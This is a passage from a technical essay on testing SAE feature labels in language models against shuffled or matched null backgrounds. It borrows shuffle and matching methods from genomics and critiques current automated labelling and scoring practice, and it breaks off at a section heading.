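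For some test statistics, a formula can replace the shuffling. Civilini, de Vico Fallani and Latora (2025), in *Higher-Order Functional Networks from Event Time Series*, looked for k-lets more common than their shorter parts would predict. If n(s) is the number of times a run s occurs, its expected count in a long sequence is approximately

n(s₁…sₖ₋₁) × n(s₂…sₖ) / n(s₂…sₖ₋₁)

The count from the formula and the average count over uShuffle-style shuffles converged as the number of shuffles rose from 10 to 1,000. No such formula exists for the activation of an SAE feature, so a researcher has to run the model on shuffled text to find out how strongly the feature fires on it.

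### Why a short passage has so little freedom

The words of "the cat sat on the mat" have 6!/2! = 360 distinct orders, but only the original order keeps the same word pairs. In the graph of word pairs, "the" has two outgoing edges, to "cat" and to "mat", and every other word has at most one. A walk that goes to "mat" first ends there with pairs left unused, so it must go to "cat" first, which fixes the rest of the order. Every shuffled copy is therefore identical to the original, and the p-value is always 1.

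A word that occurs once can be followed by only one word, so it gives the shuffle no choice. Kandel and colleagues showed that swaps can reach every valid arrangement, so a passage that allows no swap has no other arrangement, unless it begins and ends with the same word. When word pairs must be preserved, a swap requires either one word that occurs three times or two words that alternate, as in x … y … x … y. "The dog saw the cat near the door" contains "the" three times, and of the 6,720 distinct orders of its words, only one other preserves its word pairs, the grammatical but odd "the cat near the dog saw the door".

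DNA has four letters and 16 possible pairs, so even a sequence of 200 bases repeats most pairs many times. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion possible pairs, but a 200-token passage contains only 199. Most tokens in the passage occur once or twice, and the repeated ones are mainly punctuation and words such as "the" and "of". Preserving triplets requires the graph to have a vertex for each pair of adjacent tokens, and few pairs repeat within a passage.

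The number of possible arrangements can still be large. Suppose a 200-word passage contains "the" 12 times and repeats no other word. The 11 stretches between successive occurrences of "the" can come in any order, giving 11! or about 40 million arrangements. But each stretch moves as a whole and averages around 16 words, so nearly all phrases of three or four words would survive. In 200 bases of DNA, by comparison, the stretches between successive As average about three letters. A feature that responds to "pursuant to section 12" might fire just as often on the shuffled copies, even though it needs more than a pair of words to fire. Real passages repeat more words, which breaks up the stretches further, but the problem remains.

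### Pooling documents and sampling from a model

One solution is to shuffle many documents together. "Plaintiff" may occur once in a passage but 500 times in a collection of judgments, where up to 500 different words can follow it. Biologists do the same with proteins, which have an alphabet of 20 amino acids. Koulouras and Frith (2021), in *Significant non-existence of sequences in genomes and proteomes*, looked for short sequences that are surprisingly absent from all human proteins. To check their method, they used uShuffle to shuffle all the proteins together ten times while preserving the counts of single amino acids, pairs and triplets. The method found 13 significant absences in the real proteins and none in the shuffled sets.

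Pooling text documents preserves the pair counts of the collection but not those of any one document. Simcha and colleagues found the same weakness in Markov models of a whole genome. Pooling only similar documents, such as contracts with other contracts, would reduce the problem.

Another option is to fit an n-gram model to a corpus and generate new text from it. An n-gram model is a Markov chain that draws each word based on the n − 1 words before it. It can produce any amount of text, but the counts vary from sample to sample. If M tokens are drawn independently, a word with frequency p is missing from the sample with probability (1 − p)ᴹ (Riis, 2026, *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*). A word that makes up one in 100,000 tokens would therefore be missing from 37% of samples of 100,000 tokens, even though it would appear once per sample on average.

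Longer contexts do not remove the shortage of repeated material. If a five-word context occurs only once in the corpus, the model can continue it in only one way, so it copies the original. If a context never occurs, the models Riis studied fall back on a shorter one. Montemurro and Degli Esposti (2026) review such generators in *A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences* and note that higher-order models suffer from sparse data, while low-order models do not reproduce correlations across hundreds of words.

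Their own generator preserves the long-range correlations but not the word pairs. It keeps every word's frequency and arranges the words to follow random noise with the same long-range correlation as the original text. The correlation is calculated from each word's frequency rank, so it reflects how common the words are. The generator would suit a test where the rival explanation is slow variation between common and rare vocabulary, but it doesn't keep words about the same subject together.

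### Shuffling within word classes

A shuffle has more freedom when the alphabet is small, and grammatical categories provide a small alphabet. In *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024) made nonsense sentences for a brain-imaging study by replacing the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in 192 sentences. They drew each replacement at random from a pool of 1,398 words taken from the same sentences, requiring it to match the original in part of speech, grammatical role and features such as tense and number. They then corrected poor matches by hand. The procedure keeps the grammar and the function words, such as "the" and "of", but breaks up the usual combinations of meaning.

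A stricter version would apply the Euler method to parts of speech. A researcher could replace each word with its part of speech, shuffle that sequence while preserving its pair counts, and then fill each slot with a word of the right part of speech from the same passage. This would preserve the word counts and the part-of-speech pair counts, but not the word-pair counts. For a feature labelled "legal text", it would test whether specific combinations of words matter beyond vocabulary and rough grammar.

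### Shuffling blocks and neighbours

Some language researchers have shuffled short phrases while keeping each phrase whole. In *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021) used this method to study how much a model needs word order when it learns. They trained several versions of RoBERTa, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words. For one version they shuffled the single words within each sentence, and for others they shuffled chunks of two, three or four words. Another version learned from words drawn independently according to their frequency. They then trained all the models on ordinary text for several language tasks.

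Across the tasks scored by accuracy, the model trained on shuffled words averaged only 3.3 points below the one trained on normal text. With four-word chunks the gap was 1.3 points, and with independently drawn words it was 18. Most of the benefit therefore came from which words share a sentence. The scores on PAWS, a test of whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing, depended more on order:

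| Text used for the first stage of training | PAWS accuracy |
|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 94.5% |
| Shuffled two-word chunks | 93.5% |
| Shuffled words | 89.7% |
| Independently drawn words | 58.6% |

Chunk shuffles do not preserve pair counts. Shuffling the cat sentence in the chunks "the cat", "sat on" and "the mat" can give "sat on the mat the cat", which loses the pair "cat sat" and gains "mat the". In a long sentence, shuffling two-word chunks is guaranteed to keep at most about half of the pairs. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (2022), a reply to Sinha and colleagues, points out that their procedure never leaves a token in its original position. A two-word sentence is therefore always reversed, so its original order can be recovered.

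Shuffling words within small windows still disturbs pairs of adjacent words considerably. *Information Locality as an Inductive Bias for Neural Language Models* (2025) measured how uncertain a word is given the word before it. This uncertainty was 5.78 for ordinary text, 6.99 after shuffling within three-word windows, and 7.41 after shuffling within whole sentences. The three-word shuffle therefore produced about three quarters of the increase seen with the whole-sentence shuffle.

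Exchanging neighbouring words is gentler, and the number of exchanges controls the amount of disorder. Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020), in *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, made between one and seven such exchanges in 12-word sentences and measured readers' brain responses. Each exchange can break three pairs, so the pair counts change. What stayed about the same was the average pointwise mutual information between nearby words:

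PMI(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

"Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network" shuffled sentences by swapping adjacent words and measured the association between nearby words with pointwise mutual information, which is high when two words occur together more often than their separate frequencies predict. The study averaged the positive values over all pairs within four-word windows. The response in the brain's language areas did not fall even after seven swaps, but it fell to the level of a list of unconnected words when the shuffle moved related words far apart.

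Kauf and colleagues challenged the conclusion that local associations are enough. Reversing a sentence keeps every word next to its old neighbours, which preserves the mutual information, but reversed sentences produced a relatively weak response. In a separate experiment, people could often restore the order of Mollica and colleagues' lightly scrambled sentences as they read, but struggled with reversed ones. A language model may also be able to recover the meaning of lightly scrambled text, so local word associations may not be the reason a feature still fires on it.

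*Vocabulary shapes cross-lingual variation of word-order learnability in language models* (2026) uses a continuous parameter, θ, to control how much a sentence is shuffled. Each order π of the sentence has a probability proportional to exp(−θ d(π)), where d(π) is the minimum number of swaps between adjacent words needed to restore the original order. At θ = 0 all orders are equally likely, and as θ grows the sentence approaches its original order.

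### Shuffles in recent work on language models

Several recent studies of language models use plain permutation. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) measures how well Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B predict 30 tokens from the middle of a document, with the preceding tokens either in their original order or shuffled. The difference isolates the benefit of order from the benefit of having the same tokens in the context. The study uses one permutation for each target and context length, so it has no null distribution for a single document. *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) averages most of its measures over many permutations and draws error bands from the spread across permutations.

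Plain permutation is sufficient when the result barely changes under it. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) shuffled the word order of texts and examined the SAE features associated with particular languages in Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma models. Most of the same features remained, with nearly the same activation statistics. Word order therefore can't explain much of these features' activity, so a shuffle that preserves adjacent pairs would add little.

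When a result weakens under permutation, the cause is less clear. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how closely different models agree on which parts of a text receive attention. Among the Pythia models, a family of open language models, agreement was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. Part of the drop may come from text length, because the 2,048-token limit covers fewer characters when the text is scrambled. The rest could come from broken word pairs such as "New York" or from the loss of sentence structure. Separating these two explanations would require a shuffle that preserves word pairs, applied to enough pooled text that many different orderings are possible.

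## Is shuffled or matched natural text the better background, and how closely should it match?

Shuffling lets a researcher control exactly which properties the background shares with the real text, but it produces text that nobody would write. A researcher can instead search a corpus for real passages that share the chosen properties but lack the concept. Geneticists have used both kinds of background for years, and several of their studies compare the two directly.

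### Shuffled and real DNA compared

Krützfeldt, Schubach and Kircher (2020), in *The impact of different negative training data on regulatory sequence predictions*, trained programs to recognise accessible DNA, the loosely packed parts of the genome where regulatory elements tend to lie. Their positive examples were 300-base stretches of accessible DNA from human cell lines. As negative examples they used either real stretches from elsewhere in the genome, with similar G and C content, or uShuffle copies of the positive examples. They kept chromosome 8 for testing. One of their programs was a support vector machine, a classifier that here works from counts of short patterns. Its average AUC, where 0.5 is chance, depended on both backgrounds:

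| Negative examples in training | Tested against shuffled DNA | Tested against real DNA |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, keeping dinucleotide counts | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Real, matched for G and C content | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Each version did best against the background it was trained on, but the performance of the one trained on shuffles fell far more when the background changed. It had apparently learned to recognise both shuffled DNA and accessible DNA. Shuffling creates eight-letter runs that are rare in the genome, and neural networks trained on the shuffles also picked up rarer runs. The shuffling procedure may exaggerate the effect, because Krützfeldt and colleagues made 200 shuffles of each sequence and kept the one that shared the fewest eight-letter runs with the original.

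A harder test removed the shortcut by using only real accessible DNA. The programs had to separate regions accessible only in one cell line from regions accessible only in others. All of them did worse on this test, but neural networks trained with real backgrounds had an AUC about 7 points higher than those trained with shuffled ones.

Setty and Leslie (2015), in *SeqGL Identifies Context-Dependent Binding Signals in Genome-Wide Regulatory Element Maps*, also concluded that shuffles are relatively easy negatives, based on 105 experiments on where proteins bind to DNA. Their usual negative example for each binding site was a stretch of DNA 300 bases upstream. When they used dinucleotide shuffles instead, their program's performance rose significantly (p < 2 × 10⁻⁷). The text equivalent of the upstream stretch would be a passage a few hundred tokens earlier in the same document, which usually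 has the same author and subject.

Researchers often select SAE features against a background, though they don't train them against one, and selection can go wrong in the same way as training. Suppose a researcher searches 65,000 features for those whose activations differ most between contracts and shuffled contracts. The search will favour features that respond to fluent prose of any kind, and some of these will look like legal features until the researcher tests them on a novel.

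### A real background can also be too easy

A background of real sequences can still make for an easy comparison. *Interpretable prediction of DNA replication origins in S. cerevisiae* (Piroozeh, Akerman and colleagues, 2026) trained DNABERT, a language model for DNA, to separate origins, the places where yeast starts copying its DNA, from two backgrounds of real sequences. Origins usually contain a short pattern called the ACS, but the genome has over 12,000 matches to the pattern and only about 500 working origins. DNABERT's accuracy was 0.83 against random stretches of the genome and 0.72 against stretches with equally strong ACS matches.

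They then tested both versions of the model on a background that neither had seen, shuffled copies of the origins. The version trained on random stretches had an AUC of 0.69, compared with 0.90 on its original task. The version trained on ACS-matched stretches had an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.79 originally. Shuffled copies have the same base composition as origins, so the first version had probably relied heavily on composition. Each dataset had only about 300 origins, with 70% used for training, but the gap is several times the variation between repeated runs. Training with the stricter, ACS-matched background gave a lower score on the original task but a higher one on the new background.

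### When a shuffle makes nearly everything significant

In *CodingMotif*, Ding, Lorenz and Chuang (2012) encountered another problem with shuffles. They wanted to find the motif that the human protein GABP binds inside genes, using 134 short sequences where it was known to bind. They made 100 shuffles with Katz and Burge's method, which preserves the encoded protein and the counts of codon pairs. For each of the 4,096 possible six-letter sequences, the p-value was the share of shuffles that contained at least as many copies of it as the real data.

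Of these, 1,643 had a p-value of 0.02 or less. We would expect at most about 120 if the real data were just another shuffle. For a second protein, the number was 1,908. Ding and colleagues suggest that evolution had shaped a large fraction of the bases in these sequences, for many reasons besides the binding of one protein. Shuffling destroyed all of that structure, so rejecting the shuffled null gave little evidence about any particular motif. Only one of the four six-letter sequences that match GABP's known motif stood out.

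Their own method computes the null distribution exactly, using codon and dinucleotide preferences from all human genes, and it ranked those four sequences first. Part of its advantage is that it can resolve very small p-values. A hundred shuffles can't distinguish a p-value of 10⁻³ from one of 10⁻²¹, so they can't rank the strongest candidates.

English text is also non-random in many ways. Thousands of ordinary phrases, such as "in the" and "as well as", would be significantly more common in a set of contracts than in shuffled copies. Features for these phrases would therefore pass the same shuffle test as a legal feature.

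### Drawing a matched background

*BiasAway* (Khan, Riudavets Puig and colleagues, 2020) is a program that generates both kinds of background. It can shuffle each sequence as a whole or within overlapping windows of 100 bases, preserving k-let counts either way. Using windows keeps the shuffle from scattering the bases of a GC-rich stretch across the whole sequence.

To draw real sequences, the program sorts the sequences under study and a large pool of genomic sequences into one-percentage-point bins by G and C content. For each sequence under study, it then picks a random pool sequence from the same bin. A stricter option also compares how G and C content varies along the sequence. A text researcher could do the same with bins for passage length and the frequency of chosen words.

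After drawing the background, BiasAway compares the two sets on G and C content, dinucleotide frequencies and length. This check is worth copying because matching often fails unnoticed. Krützfeldt and colleagues used a different program with a tolerance of two percentage points. They later found that the program had supplied too few real sequences rich in G and C, so their models had learned to use G and C content as a clue.

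Checking can also reveal differences that the matching creates. *Predictor Construction Can Reverse Multimodal Neural Contrasts* (2026) replaced the content words in image captions with others of the same part of speech, so a caption about a running dog could become one about a jumping table. Words for people, such as "man" or "girl", appeared in 33% of the original captions and 28% of the altered ones. But in texts made of four captions, they appeared in 44% of the originals and 70% of the altered versions.

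This is probably because captions of the same image usually agree on whether it shows a person, while the replacement adds these words to each caption independently. If each of four captions has a 28% chance of containing one of these words, the chance that at least one caption does is 1 − 0.72⁴, or 73%, close to the observed 70%. The method matched single captions fairly well but did not preserve the agreement between captions of the same image.

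Sometimes a corpus doesn't contain enough good matches. The stricter method of Simcha and colleagues suggests a way around this, which is to adjust for the properties statistically. For text, a researcher could fit two models of whether a passage contains the concept:

Model 0: log-odds(concept) = α + β₁w₁ + … + βₘwₘ

Model 1: log-odds(concept) = α + β₁w₁ + … + βₘwₘ + γf

Here w₁ to wₘ are the frequencies of chosen words and f is the feature's activation. If the feature adds nothing, twice the gain in log-likelihood from Model 0 to Model 1 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. This test uses every passage, but it assumes that the words combine as in the formula and that the passages are independent. A matched background doesn't need the first assumption.

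### Shuffled text is unfamiliar to the model

Shuffled text is far out of distribution for a language model, which learns mostly from text that people wrote. It is also out of distribution for the SAE, which learned from the model's activations on ordinary text. A feature may therefore stop firing on shuffled text because the concept is gone or because the input is strange, and a feature that keeps firing may be responding to the words or to the disorder.

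Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025), in *From Noise to Narrative*, trained SAEs for each layer of the small model Pythia-160m on ordinary text, then gave the model text shuffled in chunks of different lengths. More SAE features fired on shuffled text than on the original, and the number rose as the chunks got shorter. The increase was largest in the middle layers. A feature can therefore start to fire on shuffled contracts without responding to anything legal in them.

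The direction of the error depends partly on the type of SAE. The SAEs in *Qwen-Scope* allow only a fixed number of features to fire on each token, so shuffling the text cannot increase the number that fire. Any feature that starts firing displaces another, which may stop firing even though its own input has barely changed.

The choice of background also depends on the layer. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) measured how similarly two models arrange a set of sentences, with higher scores meaning closer agreement. Agreement was 0.47 when both models were given the same sentences, 0.44 when one was given paraphrases instead, and 0.22 when one was given scrambled versions. But in the first layer, agreement was nearly as high for scrambled sentences as for intact ones, and higher than for paraphrases. Scrambled sentences fell further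 behind through the middle of the network. We can't tell from this pattern how much of the fall comes from lost meaning and how much from unfamiliar input, but it suggests that a shuffled background is safer for features in early layers.

A partial remedy is to shuffle both sides of the comparison. Suppose a feature fires on 20 of every 10,000 tokens in contracts and 2 in recipes, and that shuffling changes these rates to 8 and 5. The difference between contracts and recipes falls from 18 to 3, so the words alone account for about 17% of the original difference. Shuffling only the contracts would suggest that the words alone account for 40% of the feature's activity there, but that figure includes any firing caused by disorder. The 17% estimate assumes that disorder adds the same amount of firing to contracts and recipes. This may be wrong, but ignoring disorder amounts to assuming that it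 adds none.

### Natural text may contain the concept

A matched natural background avoids giving the model unfamiliar input, but some of it may contain the concept it is supposed to lack. For example, a corpus may label court judgments as legal text but not a shopping site's terms of service. If a feature fires on both, the researcher will count its correct responses to the terms of service as errors.

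Umarov, Li and colleagues (2021) give an example from genomics in *ReFeaFi*. Their program searches the human genome for regulatory elements, and during training it adds its own false positives to the negative examples. In the laboratory, they tested 20 regions that the program had identified as regulatory, each at least 5,000 bases from any known element. All 20 drove more gene activity than the controls, which were an empty carrier and a random sequence. The test didn't include ordinary stretches of the genome for comparison, so we can't tell how many regions would have beaten these controls regardless of what the program predicted.

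The effect on a concept claim is easy to calculate. Let a be the share of passages with the concept in which the feature fires, b the share without it, and c the share of the background that contains the concept unnoticed. The measured ratio is

a / (ca + (1 − c)b)

If a is 50% and b is 5%, the true ratio is 10. The measured ratio falls to 6.9 if 5% of the background is contaminated, and to 3.6 if 20% is. Contamination makes a real association look weaker, so a feature needs a stronger association to pass the test.

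Closer matching tends to make contamination worse. In the invented corpus described earlier, positions with words such as "shall" and "pursuant" were about nine times as likely as average to be in a legal document. If the labels had missed some legal documents at random, text from the missed documents would also be about nine times as common in the word-matched background as in the whole corpus.

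Researchers can estimate c by reading a random sample of the background, and they should do so without knowing where the feature fired. If they read only the passages that activated the feature and remove the legal ones, they inflate the ratio, because they remove the feature's apparent errors but keep the legal passages on which it did not fire.

### Matching too much

A null model that doesn't preserve everything may still preserve so much of the concept that the test has little left to detect. Krützfeldt and colleagues saw this when they increased the length of the runs their shuffles kept. Real accessible sequences contained about 47 matches to known protein-binding patterns per 300 bases, and shuffles that preserved seven-letter runs still contained about 46. For one cell line, a program found 90% of the accessible regions in the test set when trained against dinucleotide shuffles, but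 only 60% when trained against the seven-letter shuffles.

Yet for telling cell lines apart, the seven-letter shuffles worked best among the shuffled backgrounds. All the test sequences were accessible in some cell line, so learning that accessible DNA contains many binding patterns didn't help to separate them. For a third task, predicting how strongly a sequence activates a gene, shuffles that kept runs of three to five letters worked best, so the right degree of preservation depended on the task.

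Ding and colleagues made a related argument for stopping at dinucleotides. Many functional motifs are only six to eight letters long, so a background that preserves longer runs contains some of the signal the researcher is looking for. Similarly, a shuffle that preserves word pairs preserves every occurrence of the two-word legal phrase "without prejudice", so it can't be used to test whether a feature responds to that phrase.

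Whether to match the background text on a property depends on how that property relates to the concept. Matching is fair when the property only accompanies the concept. For example, the word "wait" often appears when a language model reconsiders a step in its reasoning, but it can also appear in a recipe, and plenty of reasoning never uses it. Matching on such words is needed because *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* found that for 30% to 78% of supposed reasoning features, just 30 tokens accounted for over half the activation.

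Other cues are part of what the concept means. A passage of French consists of French words, so any natural passage with the same word counts will also be French. A French feature will fire about equally on the original passages and the matched background. The ratio will be close to 1 even if the label is correct, because both sets of text contain the concept.

A single concept can have some cues that are part of it and others that only accompany it. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* identified the features associated with each language, then repeated the search after rewriting the text in Latin letters. For languages such as Hindi, the overlap between the two sets of features was typically below 0.3, where 1 means identical. Shuffling the words changed the sets much less. Vocabulary is part of what makes a text Hindi, but the script isn't, because people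 also write Hindi in Latin letters. A feature that responds only to Hindi in its native script needs a narrower label than "Hindi", and a background matched for script would help show this.

In many cases, it is less clear whether a word belongs to the concept. "Pursuant", for example, could be part of legal language or just a habit of lawyers. Genomics has the same problem with G and C content. Laboratory methods recover DNA rich in G and C more easily, but many real regulatory elements are also rich in G and C. Krützfeldt and colleagues predicted activity best with the loosest matching they tried, and called for a balance between removing the bias and keeping the signal. Someone who claims that a feature tracks legal language has to decide which words belong to the concept based on their meaning, because no statistical test can determine this.

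### A ladder of backgrounds for one feature

Testing one feature against increasingly strict backgrounds shows the effect of matching most clearly. In an invented example, a researcher labels a feature "apology" and collects 1,000 passages that contain an apology. The feature fires at least once in 60% of them. The researcher then finds four sets of natural passages of similar length that contain no apologies. Each set is matched to the apology passages on everything the previous set was, plus one more property. Matching on word counts covers only the words that activate the feature most, such as "sorry" and "regret", because no two natural passages match on every word. Matching on word-pair counts covers phrases such as "I'm sorry". Finally, the researcher writes 200 minimal pairs, in which one passage apologises and the other differs as little as possible.

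| Background | Number of passages | Feature fires in | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random text | 100,000 | 2% | 30 |
| Equal word counts | 5,000 | 24% | 2.5 |
| Equal word pairs as well | 1,200 | 40% | 1.5 |
| Equal topic as well | 300 | 48% | 1.25 |
| Minimal pairs | 200 | 45% (55% of the paired apologies) | 1.22 |

A comparison with random text can show that the feature fires more often where people apologise than elsewhere. This is enough for someone who wants to search a corpus for apologies and can tolerate mistakes, but it doesn't show whether the feature responds to apologies or only to the word *sorry*.

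Matching word counts accounts for a factor of 24 / 2 = 12, most of the original ratio of 30. Many real features would probably lose much of their enrichment under this matching, since *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) found that single tokens activated 76% of the features in one layer of an SAE for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The remaining ratio of 2.5 shows that the invented feature responds to more than the frequency of the chosen words. It might still respond to a particular phrase, because a background passage could use "sorry" in a different one, such as "a sorry state of affairs".

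If the researcher had shuffled the apologies to equalise the word counts, the feature might have fired in only 10% of the copies, for a ratio of 6. The shuffled copies and the matched natural text contain "sorry" equally often, but shuffling also breaks up every phrase and gives the model unfamiliar input, so the larger ratio isn't stronger evidence that the feature tracks apologies.

If the association persists when the background text has the same word pairs, common two-word phrases don't fully explain it. For example, "I'm sorry for your loss" contains both "I'm sorry" and "sorry for" but isn't an apology. Longer phrases, such as "sorry for the inconvenience", could still explain the association.

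Topic is the next property to match, because many apologies occur in replies to complaints. A feature for complaints would fire on these replies whether or not they contained an apology. Comparing apologies with other passages from the same kinds of document rules out the possibility that the feature responds to complaints rather than apologies, to the extent that the researcher's categories capture topic.

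Minimal pairs permit the most specific claim. An example is "I lost your keys, and I'm sorry" and "You lost your keys, and I'm sorry", where the second expresses sympathy. The word that differs should come early, because most language models process each token using only that token and the ones before it. In "I'm sorry that I lost your keys", "sorry" comes before the difference, so the feature's activation on that word is the same in both versions. The researcher should count only firings after the difference.

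Suppose that in 48 of the 200 pairs the feature fires on only one member, and that in 34 of those 48 it fires on the apology. If each member were equally likely to activate it, the probability of 34 or more apologies would be about 0.003. The feature therefore weakly distinguishes apologies from very similar passages. It might also be responding to "I" and "you", so the researcher should vary the edits and make the same edits in sentences that contain no apology or sympathy.

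*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses this kind of test on images. After matching features with concepts that people had marked, it compares images that differ in exactly one concept and checks whether the matched features change in the right direction. It is harder to change only one concept in text, because changing a word often also changes the grammar, topic or tone.

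### Reporting every rung

There is a good case for reporting the ratio against every background, from random text to minimal pairs, because readers may disagree about which cues belong to a concept. Someone who considers "sorry" part of what an apology is can use the ratio against random text, while someone interested in whether the model separates apology from sympathy can use the ratio against minimal pairs. It is also useful to see where the ratio drops, since a feature whose ratio falls from 30 to 2.5 once the words match has a different explanation from one whose ratio stays at 20 until the topic matches.

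Reporting the number of passages is just as important, because stricter backgrounds usually have fewer. With 20 minimal pairs instead of 200, only about five would differ. Even if all five favoured the apology, the p-value would be 0.03, and with one exception it would be 0.19. Failing the test on so few pairs is therefore weak evidence against the label.

The main objection is that a ladder lets researchers choose a rung after seeing the results. They could report all five ratios in an appendix but only the ratio of 30 in the summary, or treat success on any rung as support for the label. If the five tests were independent and the feature had no association with the concept, the chance of at least one significant result at the 0.05 level would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The real figure would probably be lower because the tests share the same apologies, but it would still exceed 5%. A sceptic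 could also misuse the ladder by adding stricter matches until the feature fails.

Researchers can limit this by stating the claim and choosing which rung they will use to test it before they run the comparison. They can then use the other rungs to describe the feature, but not as further chances to pass. Stating the claim in advance is hard when the label came from looking at the feature's activity, so they need to divide the texts first. They can choose the label, the matching rules and the deciding rung on one part, then run the test on the other. Krützfeldt and colleagues did something similar, choosing their backgrounds on chromosome 21 and reporting most of their results on chromosome 8.

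Matching on "equal topic" could mean using text from the same website, subject category or document, and each choice gives a different background. A researcher who states only the level of matching in advance can still try all three, so the advance statement also has to include the matching rule and its tolerance.

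## What backgrounds do feature labels use now, and what happens when the words are matched?

Researchers usually test feature labels against randomly drawn text, the loosest kind of background, and some labels have no background. This table shows the common choices and what differs, besides the concept, between the two sides of each comparison.

| Background | What researchers compare the active text with | Low-order statistics that differ |
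|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing; a language model summarises the strongest examples | No comparison, so any word the examples share can become the label |
| Random negatives | Passages from the whole corpus where the feature is inactive | Counts of nearly all words and word pairs |
| Hard negatives | Inactive passages that resemble the active ones | Fewer, but the word that triggers the feature may still be missing |
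| Contrasting corpora | A second corpus that lacks the concept | Each corpus's typical words, phrases and formatting |
| Annotated positions | Positions outside the regions that experts have marked | In DNA, the share of G and C and the counts of three-base codons |

### Labels made from the strongest examples

Much of current practice goes back to OpenAI, where Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to label neurons in the older model GPT-2. (A neuron is a unit of the language model itself, not of an SAE.) *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a version of the procedure for SAE features:

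1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 lines of web text and record the feature's activation on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10.
2. Show GPT-4 five of the 20 fragments with the highest activations and ask when the feature fires. The answer becomes the label.
3. Give the label to GPT-3.5, which predicts the activation on each token of five other strong fragments and five random ones.
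4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

The label comes from the second step, where GPT-4 has only the inactive tokens inside the fragments for comparison. This makes it hard to choose between labels such as "legal text" and "the word *shall*".

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) gives an example of how wrong such a label can be. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features, labels one GPT-2 feature "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", but the feature fires on 47.5% of all the paper's inputs. Even if it fired on every input that contained such an adjective, its enrichment would be only 1 / 0.475, or about 2.1.

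The choice of examples also affects the label. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, found that labels based only on the examples that activate a feature most strongly tended to be concise but failed to describe the weaker ones. Sampling evenly across the activation range could produce labels too broad to be informative.

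The third step adds a background of random fragments. Random text alone isn't enough because, as Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* points out, neurons activate so rarely that random inputs give the scorer little to predict. Mixing in strong examples reduces the compute needed for scoring, but Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that it introduces bias.

The researchers warned, in OpenAI's account of the original work, that even high-scoring labels only describe a correlation and could do very poorly on other kinds of text. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the stricter claim that a neuron activates on all texts that refer to the labelled concept and on no others. Even GPT-4's most confident labels had high error rates.

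### Why random negatives favour labels that name a word

Paulo and colleagues replaced token-by-token prediction with yes-or-no questions that take less compute. In detection, a language model is given a label and a passage and predicts whether the feature fires anywhere in the passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they fit the label. Researchers often report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of active passages the model accepts and the share of inactive passages it rejects.

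EleutherAI, a research group that develops open tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word *stop*" has high recall because it covers every firing, but low precision because it also covers many occurrences of the word where the feature doesn't fire.

Suppose the feature fires on the word "stop" once in 20,000 tokens and stays inactive on it once in 5,000 tokens. The label "the word *stop*" is then right about only one occurrence in five. But only about 0.6% of random 32-token inactive passages contain "stop", so the label matches every active passage and almost no inactive ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.997, compared with 1 for the correct label. With 50 random inactive passages, there is a 73% chance that none contains "stop" and the two labels tie.

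A formula in Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, shows what matching would change. If a rule for accepting passages uses only some statistic S, then

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ × (1 + TV)

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the active and inactive passages in the probability of any event defined by S. The inequality holds when S is the set of word counts, although Chen uses it to study how the software marks tokens. If the active and inactive passages have the same distribution of word counts, TV is zero and a label that depends only on those counts scores 0.5, the same as guessing. In the "stop" example, TV is 0.994. If every negative contained "stop", TV would be zero and only the correct label would beat chance.

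Random negatives are better at exposing labels that name only a word when the word is common. Suppose a feature is inactive on most occurrences of a word that makes up one token in 50. About 48% of random 32-token passages contain the word, so a label that names only the word scores about 0.76 on detection. Paulo and colleagues point out that such labels can do well on fuzzing but worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common. Comparing the two scores is therefore much more likely to expose a label that names only "of" than one that names only "pursuant".

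Some researchers now add harder negatives. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests each label on up to 50 active passages, 50 random inactive ones, and up to 50 inactive ones in which a feature with a similar decoder direction fires. For the "stop" feature, the similar feature might respond to "stop" in general, which would provide the negatives needed, inactive passages that contain "stop". But if it responds to "quit", the label "the word *stop*" would still do well. Searching for inactive passages that contain the feature's strongest words would be a more direct test.

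Another test is to write new text that fits the label and check whether the feature fires. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identifies eight features with automated interpretability scores above 0.9 that did not fire on any of the texts generated for them. Three of the eight may have failed to fire because the generated passages began with the relevant words. Other features fired on at least 80% of the generated texts and seemed interpretable to a human reader, but had automated scores of 0.6 or lower. The usual score can therefore be low for good labels as well as high for bad ones.

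### Scoring well without reading the label

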